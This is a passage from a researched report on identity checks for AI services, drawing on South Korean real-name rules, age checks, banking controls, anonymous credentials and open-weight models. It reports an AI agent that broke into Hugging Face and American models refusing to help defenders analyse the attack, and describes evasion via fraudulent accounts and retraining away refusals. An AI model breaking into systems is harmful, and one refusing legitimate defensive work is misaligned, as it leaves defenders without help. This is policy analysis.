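OpenAI could study whether verification changes what people ask about by comparing how often users in Italy raised medical, sexual or political subjects before and after they verified. A similar country without a compulsory check could serve as a control. The company already analyses the general topics of conversations to predict users' ages, so it probably has the tools, and it could publish the totals without exposing any individual.

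### People without accepted documents

Some people can't pass a document check because they have no official ID. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Roughly half were children, who would rarely need to verify an AI account, but that still leaves hundreds of millions of adults. Others have ID that the companies won't accept. OpenAI takes IDs only from supported countries for its API check, and both companies reject expired documents and digital driving licences.

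The software can also fail on a valid document. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese with an account under an English name. The system reported a mismatch and blocked further attempts, even though the developer also had a passport with the English name. This is a single case, told only by the developer. But OpenAI's staff can't override these results, just as they can't for Daybreak, so an error that a person could fix in a minute can become permanent.

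A refusal has worse consequences in some cases than in others. The developer could keep using the models that were already available, and an adult in ChatGPT's teen mode can still ask most questions. An Italian who can't pass the compulsory check may lose the whole account.

### Whether accountable accounts are worth it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wants all online services to stop verifying ages where the law doesn't require it. In an article about Discord's announcement of age checks for users worldwide, EFF (2026) argues that identity data tends to leak eventually, that users can't inspect the safeguards, and that abuse survivors and political dissidents rely on pseudonyms to speak freely. It adds that no current method protects privacy, works for everyone and is consistently accurate.

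The argument about pseudonyms applies a little differently to chatbots. A Discord user mainly needs to hide their name from other members, and Discord can check an ID without showing the name to those members. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the company is the only other party, so a user is anonymous only if the company doesn't know who they are. The EFF's worry about trust is therefore at least as strong for chatbots.

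The best case for identity checks starts with making bans harder to escape. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). If each account required a passport and a live face scan, a banned user would have to recruit an accomplice or defeat the check to return. People may also behave better if they know the police could trace them, and with fewer attackers the company could loosen its filter.

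Identity checks could also help people a company wrongly suspects. Users appealed 52,000 of Anthropic's bans in that period, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 of them. If Anthropic wrongly suspects a user of being a minor or of evading an earlier ban, the user could correct the mistake with an identity document. But a document is little help to someone whose innocent question about malware looked malicious.

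Anthropic can't get most of these benefits by checking only a few people. Someone asked for a passport can abandon the account and open another, which needs no document until Anthropic flags it too. To make bans last, the company would have to check everyone at sign-up, or at least everyone who wants a dangerous capability. OpenAI's API check comes closer to this, since developers must pass it before they can use certain models.

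Lasting bans also conflict with deleting identity data quickly. To recognise a banned person who comes back, a company or its vendor has to keep something from the earlier check. It could keep a coded version of the document number and delete the images, but someone who first used a passport could return with a driving licence. A stored face template would probably catch them, but the company would then hold biometric data on people who had done nothing wrong, unless it kept templates only for those it had banned.

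## What identity rules achieved in South Korea, on adult websites and in banking

There is very little published evidence on whether identity checks reduce misuse of AI models. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer that promised to screen users who need a lot of output, but they scored the developer 0% for proof that its access controls and other containment measures would be enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that checking the identity and plans of customers who rent large amounts of computing power would deter misuse, but this is a prediction about a proposed system.

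A company could find out by requiring an identity document from a random half of its new accounts, then comparing how many accounts in each half it later banned for misuse. If it normally banned one new account in a thousand, it would ban about 100 of 100,000 accounts without the check. If the check halved misuse, it would ban about 50 of 100,000 accounts with it, and that difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. The company would have to stop people who failed the check from opening an account in the group without it, and it still wouldn't know how many had gone to a competitor.

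Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from other services that have had to identify their users.

### Real names for online comments in South Korea

From July 2007, South Koreans had to verify their identity before they could comment on the country's largest websites. Lawmakers were reacting to a series of vicious anonymous attacks on individuals. The rule covered 35 sites at first and 153 from 2009, when it was extended to every site with more than 100,000 daily users. A credit agency usually checked the person's name against their resident registration number. The site had to keep the record until six months after the comment came down. People could still post under a nickname, which hid their identity from other readers but not from the police.

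*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) compared two discussion forums before and after the rule took effect. On a large portal's forum, where people used nicknames, the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same weeks of 2006, when there was no rule, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed after the rule, going from 4.66% to 4.71%.

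This is decent evidence that swearing fell by about a quarter on the nickname forum, but the reason is less clear. Most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new in July 2007. The publicity may have mattered more than the check, by reminding people that the police could trace them.

Cho and Kim also looked at individuals who had sworn in the month before the rule. About 32% of them swore again in the following month, compared with 30% in 2006, so the rule doesn't seem to have reformed them on average. The results by posting frequency conflicted. The most frequent posters accounted for most of the improvement in the forum's totals, but in the individual results frequent posters got worse and people who had posted only once improved.

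Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, studied another portal for ten days before and ten days after the change. Abuse fell only in replies to abusive posts, so the rule may have worked mainly by deterring people from retaliating in anger. They also found that people wrote less and deleted more of what they had written. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* likewise found fewer comments on the portal Daum, but Cho and Kim found no lasting drop in participation.

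Poynter (2012) relays a report that the regulator's own research found malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Poynter does not make clear whether this means 0.9% of the earlier number or 0.9 percentage points, but either way the effect was much smaller than the one Cho and Kim found on a single forum.

In July 2011 attackers stole the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of the websites Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. After the breach, the government planned to drop its real-name rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). The rule was probably not the only reason these sites held so much data, since many sites had collected it before the rule began in 2007.

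### Why the court struck the rule down

On 23 August 2012, before the government had dropped the rule, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously declared it unconstitutional. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that an identity check could in principle serve it. But they thought the state could pursue the aim in less intrusive ways. The police could often trace an abuser through an internet address, and websites could remove illegal comments. A determined abuser could defeat the check by using someone else's name and number.

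The judges also objected that the rule applied to almost everyone on most major websites all year round. They wrote that it "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post. Sites might have to keep identity records indefinitely if nobody deleted the comments, which made leaks more likely.

The judges saw little benefit to weigh against these costs. They cited the regulator's research, which showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting comments. They also noted that users could move to foreign websites, and that the regulator had exempted social networks, which were becoming more popular. YouTube had already avoided the rule in 2009 by switching off uploads for its Korean setting, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

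In the *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the court struck down identity checks on people posting political comments at news sites during election campaigns. But it later upheld, by five votes to four, checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The court's 2012 reasoning would be a stronger argument against a passport check for everyone who uses a chatbot than against one for people who want help developing exploits.

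Identity checks are probably less effective for AI requests than for online comments in South Korea. The victim of a public insult can complain to the police, who then need the commenter's name. Requests to a chatbot are private, so nobody will look up the user's name unless the company's filter or reviewers notice something. A user who expects to get past the filter therefore has little reason to fear the check. Online libel in South Korea could also lead to up to three years in prison, whereas asking an AI model about malware is often legal.

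### Age checks on adult websites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking visitors from nearly all of those states, while its two biggest competitors ignored the laws.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in each state that had passed an age-verification law with those in a weighted mix of other states, to estimate what would have happened without the law. This method is called synthetic control. A later version, *Age verification and public adaptation*, reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51% and searches for the main non-complying site were up 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can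 make a user appear to be in another place, were up 23.6%.

These percentages show the direction of the change but not how many people gave up, because each search term started from a different level. Google also works out a user's state from their internet address, so someone who turned on a VPN and kept searching would look like someone who had stopped.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got around this with a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. The panel's software records the sites people visit and for how long, even when they use a VPN. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites before the restrictions:

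- about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, so nothing changed
- about 30 continued on the complying sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs
- about 10 moved from complying to non-complying sites
- about 10 stopped

Of the time spent on complying sites, roughly three fifths continued, one fifth moved elsewhere and one fifth stopped. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. The panel included no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and did not capture private browsing.

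The study is also mostly about blocking rather than identity checks. An adult in Texas who was willing to show Pornhub a driving licence couldn't do so, and had to use a VPN, go elsewhere or give up. A site that offered a check would have kept some of these people. The figures are therefore better evidence of how easily people get around a restriction than of how many would refuse to show a document.

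Britain has more evidence about actual checks, which became compulsory for most sites with pornography on 25 July 2025. The communications regulator Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts over 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of that year. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, another ten blocked British visitors, and 26 did neither. A quarter or fewer of the less popular sites had checks. Pornhub told the BBC that its British visitors had fallen by 77% (*Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*), though some may have come back through VPNs.

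Ofcom also recorded the browsing of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. Its *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 8% visited a pornography site within 28 days. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests the checks turned many children away. But 47% of the sites they visited had no check.

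One 14-year-old boy had taken part in an earlier round of the study, when he visited only Pornhub, for 26 minutes in a month. In the later round he visited 25 sites for about an hour in total, including 25 minutes on one site without an age check. He is only one child, and he was older by then. But his case fits Ofcom's conclusion that checks work on individual sites but not yet across the market, because users move to sites without them.

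AI companies might lose fewer people in these ways. VPNs defeat the American laws because the laws depend on where the user is, but a VPN would not help someone avoid the check if a company checked every user in every country. Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography sites, while only a few companies offer the most capable AI models, so someone who needs the best model has few alternatives. But people could still leave as easily as the boy did if an older or downloadable model can answer their questions.

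### Customer checks in banking

Banks have checked their customers for decades. A bank has to confirm who a new customer is and judge how risky they are. If the customer is a company, the bank also tries to find out who ultimately owns it. The bank then watches for unusual payments and reports suspicious ones. 11:FS's *AML is the world's most ineffective policy experiment* describes how the police are supposed to follow up these reports by freezing assets and arresting people. American stockbrokers have similar duties, including a written programme for identifying customers, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a comparable system for AI agents.

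By published estimates, money-laundering controls achieve very little. In 2011 the United Nations put their success rate at 0.2%, according to interest.co.nz. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. Ledger Insights gives Pol's figure as about 0.05%. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, writes that illicit finance has stayed at roughly 2% to 5% of the world economy despite heavy spending on controls.

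Such estimates are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. If the authorities seized 0.2% of a total equal to 5% of the world economy, the same seizures would be 0.5% of a total equal to 2%. That is still tiny, so uncertainty about the total doesn't make the policy look effective.

A better objection is that the share of money seized is a poor measure of success. Suppose the controls force criminals to pay launderers 10% of their income. This would cost them 50 times as much as losing 0.2% to the police and might put some people off crime, but it would not appear in the seizure figures.

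Bank reports can also help investigations that start elsewhere. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises an article in the journal *Crime and Justice*, which found that such reports frequently add details or corroborating evidence to American investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers. The article on interest.co.nz argues that arrests and seizures are only steps towards the real goal of preventing crime. This is fair, but the 0.2% figure also measures only a step towards that goal.

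Researchers can't easily settle the dispute by comparing countries. Ferwerda (2018) points out in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* that virtually all countries follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. That leaves no ordinary country without controls for comparison. The estimates also cover the whole system, so they can't show what checking customers' identities achieves without the monitoring that follows.

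An AI company can read a user's whole conversation, which often reveals more about the person's purpose than a payment reveals to a bank. But an AI company can't take back an answer, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze money weeks after a suspicious transfer. A bank also does some good if it stops a tenth of criminal payments, but stopping a tenth of the people who want help with a biological weapon would leave nearly all of the danger.

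### Fraudulent and resold AI accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how organised groups get around an AI company's restrictions. It reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

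Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so such developers use services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

Requiring a passport for each account would make replacement accounts more expensive. If a reseller paid people $50 per verified account (an invented figure), 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, or about 7 cents per exchange. A company that trains large AI models could probably afford that. Finding 24,000 willing people might be harder than paying them, especially under a rule like OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one API account. The reseller might then put more traffic through fewer accounts, which would make them easier to detect.

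Anthropic identified the developers without checking passports. For example, it matched technical records of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of some of the company's senior staff. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says the operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most. Its announcement gives no figures for the effect.

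Resale also means that a check on the account holder may not identify the person asking the question. Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting, either. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that compared 28 resale connections with the real models on their answers to obscure factual questions. Seven connections did not match the model they advertised, and most of those seven claimed to offer expensive Claude models. In another audit, cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), 45.83% of model identity tests failed. Some buyers may be honest people in countries where Claude isn't available. If identity checks drive more honest people to resellers, those people could lose privacy without the AI company learning who they are.

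In February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts linked to five hacking groups affiliated with the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the accounts for routine work such as translation, research and fixing code. The closures show that OpenAI could find at least some state-backed users after they had signed up, but they don't show whether a passport check would have kept those users out.

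### Which attackers a check deters

The evidence from outside AI suggests a rough ranking of attackers by how much an identity check would deter them. The ranking is an inference, since nobody has measured this deterrent effect on AI accounts.

| Attacker | Likely deterrence | Reason | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Strong | Has to stop and attach a name to the request | Angry replies in South Korea |
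| Opportunistic | Moderate | Will spend a few minutes on a way round, but not much money | Adult websites |
| Organised | Weak | Can pay other people to open accounts | Resold Claude accounts, money laundering |
| State-backed | Very weak | Has a government that can issue genuine documents in false names | Accounts that OpenAI closed |

A check that mainly deters impulsive and opportunistic attackers can reduce the number of attackers much more than it reduces the harm they do. Suppose that out of 1,000 attackers, 700 are impulsive, 250 opportunistic, 45 organised and 5 state-backed, and that a check deters 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% of these groups respectively. It would leave 306 attackers, a drop of 69%. But if each organised or state-backed attacker does 100 times as much harm as any other attacker, total harm would fall by only 27%. A company that loosened its filter because so few verified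 users were attackers would be loosening it for attackers who were more dangerous on average.

The figures would be more encouraging for a company that mostly worries about teenagers trying out malware than for one that mostly worries about foreign intelligence services. A passport check would do little to hinder those services, while inconveniencing everyone else.

A lone person planning a biological attack doesn't fit neatly into the ranking. They may be as determined as an organised group but have nobody to open accounts for them. If they have a clean record, they can pass the check with their own passport, and if they expect to die or go to prison, they may not care that the police can trace them. The check would mainly help by making it hard for them to come back after the company had noticed the plan and banned them.

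## Proving eligibility without revealing a name

A company that uses passport checks to make bans last has to keep some identity data, which can leak. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been designing credentials that would let a company recognise a returning person without learning who they are.

### How an anonymous credential works

An anonymous credential is a digital proof that its holder meets a condition, such as being an adult, without revealing who the holder is. The issuer, which could be a government or a bank, checks the person's passport once. During that check, the person's phone creates a long random secret and keeps it. The issuer signs a credential that contains the person's date of birth and is mathematically tied to the secret. It also records that it has issued the credential for that passport number.

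When an AI company later asks for proof of age, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the company that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the phone sent the credential itself, companies could use the issuer's signature to track the person, because it would be the same every time.

A game with two balls shows how someone can prove a statement without revealing the details behind it. A colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green one that look identical to them. A friend wants to prove that the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. But the colour-blind person never learns which ball is red. For a credential, the statement might be "this issuer signed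 a credential for me, and the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago".

A proof of age doesn't stop one adult from opening fifty accounts. To prevent that, the phone also sends a tag, which it computes from the secret and the name of the service:

tag = H(secret, service)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can feasibly work back from the tag to the secret. A person always gets the same tag at the same service and a different one at every other service, and nobody without the secret can tell that two tags belong to one person. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the tag was computed from the user's secret, so a user can't make one up.

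### A banned user tries to return

Suppose Maria gets a credential from her government and opens an account with an AI company that accepts credentials only from that issuer. Her phone proves that she is over 18 and sends the tag 7f3a (real tags are much longer). A month later the company catches her building ransomware, closes the account and adds 7f3a to its list of banned tags.

Maria tries again with a new email address and a VPN. Her phone can only compute the tag 7f3a, so the AI company refuses her. Her dating site account, where her tag is c91e, is unaffected because the site can't tell that she is the person the company banned.

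| Who is looking | What they learn from the credential | What they can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | 7f3a is an adult, and is the person it banned | Her name, her birth date and her other accounts |
| The issuer | Maria has a credential | Where she uses it |
| Both together | Maria is one of the issuer's credential holders, and so is 7f3a | Whether Maria is 7f3a |

The last row depends on how many people hold credentials and when they use them. If Maria enrolled at 14:02 and 7f3a appeared at 14:03, the company and the issuer could compare their records and guess that 7f3a is Maria.

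The company can therefore exclude Maria for good, which preserves one kind of accountability. But the police can't use the credential to find her, so it lacks the deterrent that may have reduced swearing on South Korean forums. A designer could let a court unmask holders, but then everyone's anonymity would depend on whoever held the unmasking key.

### Tokens that a service can't recognise

Some systems use a simpler tool, the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign something without seeing it. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside.

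In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, here 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and taking the remainder again, which should give back the original number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the steps are much the same:

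1. The phone picks a token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7.
2. The issuer signs it. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14.
4. A service checks the pair 5 and 14. Since 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 or 14 when the phone uses them later.

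*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes giving each person a limited stock of such tokens, which their browser would spend to show websites that a human is responsible for the visit. The tokens are more private than a tag because a website can't link two visits by the same person. But this also makes them nearly useless for bans. Porcelli acknowledges that a website couldn't keep an abusive visitor out, while the issuer, which could refuse to supply more tokens, would never see the abuse. An AI company that wants lasting bans needs something like a tag, which lets it link all of a user's visits.

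### The proposal for personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, applied these ideas to telling people from machines online. The group, which included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, worried that AI would make fake accounts cheap and convincing, and that websites would respond by demanding everyone's legal identity. A personhood credential would show only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and nobody could link the holder's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer worked together.

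They also want several competing issuers, so that no single institution can decide who can take part online. Having several issuers weakens bans, because a person with credentials from five issuers has five tags at each service. A service could also allow several unlinked accounts per credential, which some users would value because a limit of one account would put their medical questions in the same record as their work.

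In the earlier example, an attacker had a 1% chance of success per account. With five issuers and three accounts per credential, the attacker would get fifteen accounts and succeed about 14% of the time. That is much worse for the company, but still far better than letting the attacker open a hundred accounts with a hundred email addresses.

World may be the largest existing system of this kind. It scans people's irises and, by its own count, has verified about 18 million people. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the company that led its development. Adler and colleagues disclose this connection and say they don't endorse any particular system.

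### The EU identity wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents, by 24 December 2026. Only three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cites a Latvian official who says practically no country will meet the deadline.

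The wallet can hold an identity credential that is unique to each person within a country, which would be a good basis for bans. But Porcelli finds two privacy problems with its current design. If the wallet shows the credential in the ordinary way, services can recognise it and share what they know about its holder. Giving each wallet many single-use copies prevents this, but the issuer can still recognise any copy that a service sends back. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve both problems, but the Commission's model app, on which countries can base their own, doesn't switch them on.

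The wallet can also create a separate pseudonym for each service, much like Maria's tag. But users can delete a pseudonym and get another, so a banned user could return within minutes. The Commission's technical documents call for a version that limits this, but the current design doesn't support it. For now, the wallet may reveal more than necessary about honest users and still not give an AI company a reliable way to keep banned users out.

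### Age proofs already in use

Proving only an age is easier, and more systems can do it. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* describes an app that shows a service only whether the user is old enough. Five countries, including France and Italy, took up the design, and the Commission declared it technically ready in April 2026. Biometric Update reported that zero-knowledge proofs were then ready on Android but not on iPhones, whose users would get a batch of age certificates instead. The provider has seen each certificate it issues, so it could identify a user if a service passed one back. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the specifications suggest zero-knowledge proofs but don't ensure that nobody can link a user's visits. EDRi also points out that the app excludes people without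 a suitable phone or ID.

*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) lists Apple Wallet and Microsoft Entra as examples of selective disclosure, in which the user shows some fields of a signed document and hides the rest. This can hide a name and address, but services may still be able to recognise the signature. Longfellow, designed by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat at Google, instead produces a zero-knowledge proof from an existing digital ID. This takes under a second on a phone and doesn't require governments to change how they issue the ID.

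Persona, which checks documents for OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a system called Relay in July. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) explains that Relay uses blind signatures to hide which business asked for a check, while still letting Persona bill that business. Persona would learn that Maria had proved her age, but not that she had done so to use a chatbot. Persona still receives her document or selfie, so Relay does little to reduce what a thief could steal. The announcement does not indicate that OpenAI or Anthropic uses Relay.

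Anthropic already accepts a digital proof of age. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, users it suspects of being under 18 can share an "over 18" attribute from an app made by the verification company Yoti, and Anthropic learns only whether they passed. But Anthropic does not accept digital IDs for its separate identity check.

The refusal makes sense for a screenshot, which anyone can edit. But a genuine digital ID carries the issuer's signature, which a company can check and which is much harder to forge than a photo of a plastic card. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can already fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Accepting signed digital IDs could improve both security and privacy.

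None of these age proofs would have kept Maria out, because they show that a user is an adult but not whether it is the same adult as before.

### Borrowed and rented credentials

Maria could also come back with someone else's credential. Porcelli cites research on Idena, a network that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, which found that organisers paid participants for access to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25.

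A tag limits a purchased credential to one account per service, and any ban also applies to the seller. But a seller who never uses AI models loses nothing from a ban. The seller also takes less risk than someone who rents out an account opened with a passport, because the police can't trace the credential back to them. Anonymous credentials might therefore be a weaker obstacle than passports for organised groups such as the resellers of Claude accounts.

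Issuers could require holders to prove regularly that they still control their credentials, but this is hard to do without collecting more data. Cryptographers have also designed tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which makes selling one dangerous. This might deter people from selling tokens to strangers, but an attacker's close relative would probably still be willing to share one.

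### Lost phones and cancelled credentials

If Maria loses her phone, she needs a new credential. It would normally come with a new secret, which would give her a new tag and end her ban. A banned user could therefore escape the ban by falsely claiming to have lost a phone.

The issuer could prevent this by keeping a copy of her secret and putting it on the new phone. But the issuer could then compute her tag at every service and, with a service's help, find her account. Maria could keep her own backup, but the issuer would still have to decide what to do when someone said they had lost the backup too. Credentials that expire cause the same problem if each renewal creates a new secret, so one-year credentials would limit bans to a year.

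Issuers also need to cancel stolen credentials and let services know which ones are cancelled. In a simple design, the service looks up the credential's position in a public list. *ShadowPath* (2026) points out that two services that see the same position can tell they have the same visitor, even if the age proof itself is perfectly private. It proposes that the wallet look up the credential's status and prove that the credential is still valid without revealing its position. The service still has to require a recent version of the list, or a stolen credential could keep working after the issuer cancels it.

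Whoever can cancel credentials has power over the people who rely on them. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer could also help state-backed hackers by creating credentials for people who don't exist, and an AI company that never sees a name would struggle to notice. The company could stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would shut out all of the issuer's honest users.

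Services may also ask users for more proofs if those proofs are private. A credential could prove nationality as easily as age, so a company facing another order like the one in June could perhaps bar foreigners without collecting passports. That would protect people's documents but also make foreigners easier to exclude.

### What the conversation gives away

The credential hides Maria's name only if nothing else, such as a card payment, reveals it. Her internet address may also connect her visits to different services. Her prompts can reveal even more. If she once asked the chatbot to improve her CV, her name and employers are stored in the same account as her questions about her health. A zero-knowledge proof at sign-up doesn't prevent this, so users would still need the service to delete their chats soon and limit who can read them.

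Anonymity is hardest to keep for a security tester who wants an exploit for a client's server. A professional body could issue anonymous credentials to certified testers, letting an AI company confirm their qualifications without learning their names. But the AI company also needs to know that the server's owner has agreed to the test. The owner could sign a digital permission for certain systems and dates, and the tester could show it with the request. The AI company would then know the target, and since few people are likely to be testing that server in a given week, it might easily identify the tester.

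## Open-weight models, where neither filter nor identity check binds

A security tester who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't need a credential, because no company sees the request. Classifiers, account reviews and identity checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect a copy that runs elsewhere. Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain the model until it stops refusing.

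Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The US government's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

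Some users of open models still face checks. Many people reach these models through a hosting company, which can log requests and run its own filter, and anyone who rents computers to run a model has an account with a cloud provider. People with their own hardware avoid both, but the strongest models need a lot of it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a version of Z.ai's next model, has 320 billion parameters, though the blog post *a year to fix security* argues that just about anyone with some savings could run it day and night. Less committed attackers may only have to wait. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

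### What open weights offer

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several benefits of open weights. People can run the model without sending any data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change. Someone who had built a product on a downloaded model in June 2026 would not have lost it when the US government restricted Fable 5, and no company could have secretly weakened the model's answers. A breach or subpoena at an AI company also can't expose these users' conversations, because the company never received them.

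Outside researchers can learn more from weights than from a chat window. They can examine the model's activations, repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, and measure what it can do without a filter. AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to weights.

Open weights also let people build things that no large company would sell them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. These are good arguments for open models in general, but they are little help in deciding whether companies should release the most capable ones, because the cassava model is small enough to run on a phone.

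A case from July is more relevant to the frontier. An AI agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), to contain the attack. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that leading American models had refused to analyse data from the break-in because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the story, but the explanation came from Hugging Face. Verified access might have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had already had it, since a company can't wait two days for approval during an attack.

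### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights can't monitor how people use them, ban anyone, repair the safeguards in existing copies or take the model back. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the June order, but if a downloadable model turned out to be seriously dangerous, its developer could only ask people to delete it.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that safety-testing the original model reveals little about the safety of versions derived from it. Other people retrain the model, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and publish the results, and nobody has to test those versions before someone uses them.

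Z.ai seems to take some of this seriously. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access while it tested and strengthened its controls, then released the weights to everyone.

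### Marginal risk

Neither list settles whether a particular release does more harm than good. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk, or how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing if many videos already explain it.

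Their test has six steps. A recent experiment with Firefox, which they did not discuss, shows how it works:

1. Identify the threat. A criminal studies a published security fix, works out which flaw it repairs, and attacks people whose browsers don't have the fix yet.
2. Consider the risk without open models. Skilled people could already do this, but it took a lot of time.
3. Consider existing defences. Browsers install updates automatically, but the code for a fix can become public before the update reaches users.
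4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.
6. State the uncertainties. The experiment ran offline, the victim had to visit a malicious web page, and the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

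GLM-5.3 clearly helps attackers, mainly by making an old kind of attack cheap. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, could build working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and that Anthropic's public models could build some too with their safeguards turned off. GLM-5.3 therefore helps criminals a lot if those safeguards work, but only a little if criminals can easily get past them.

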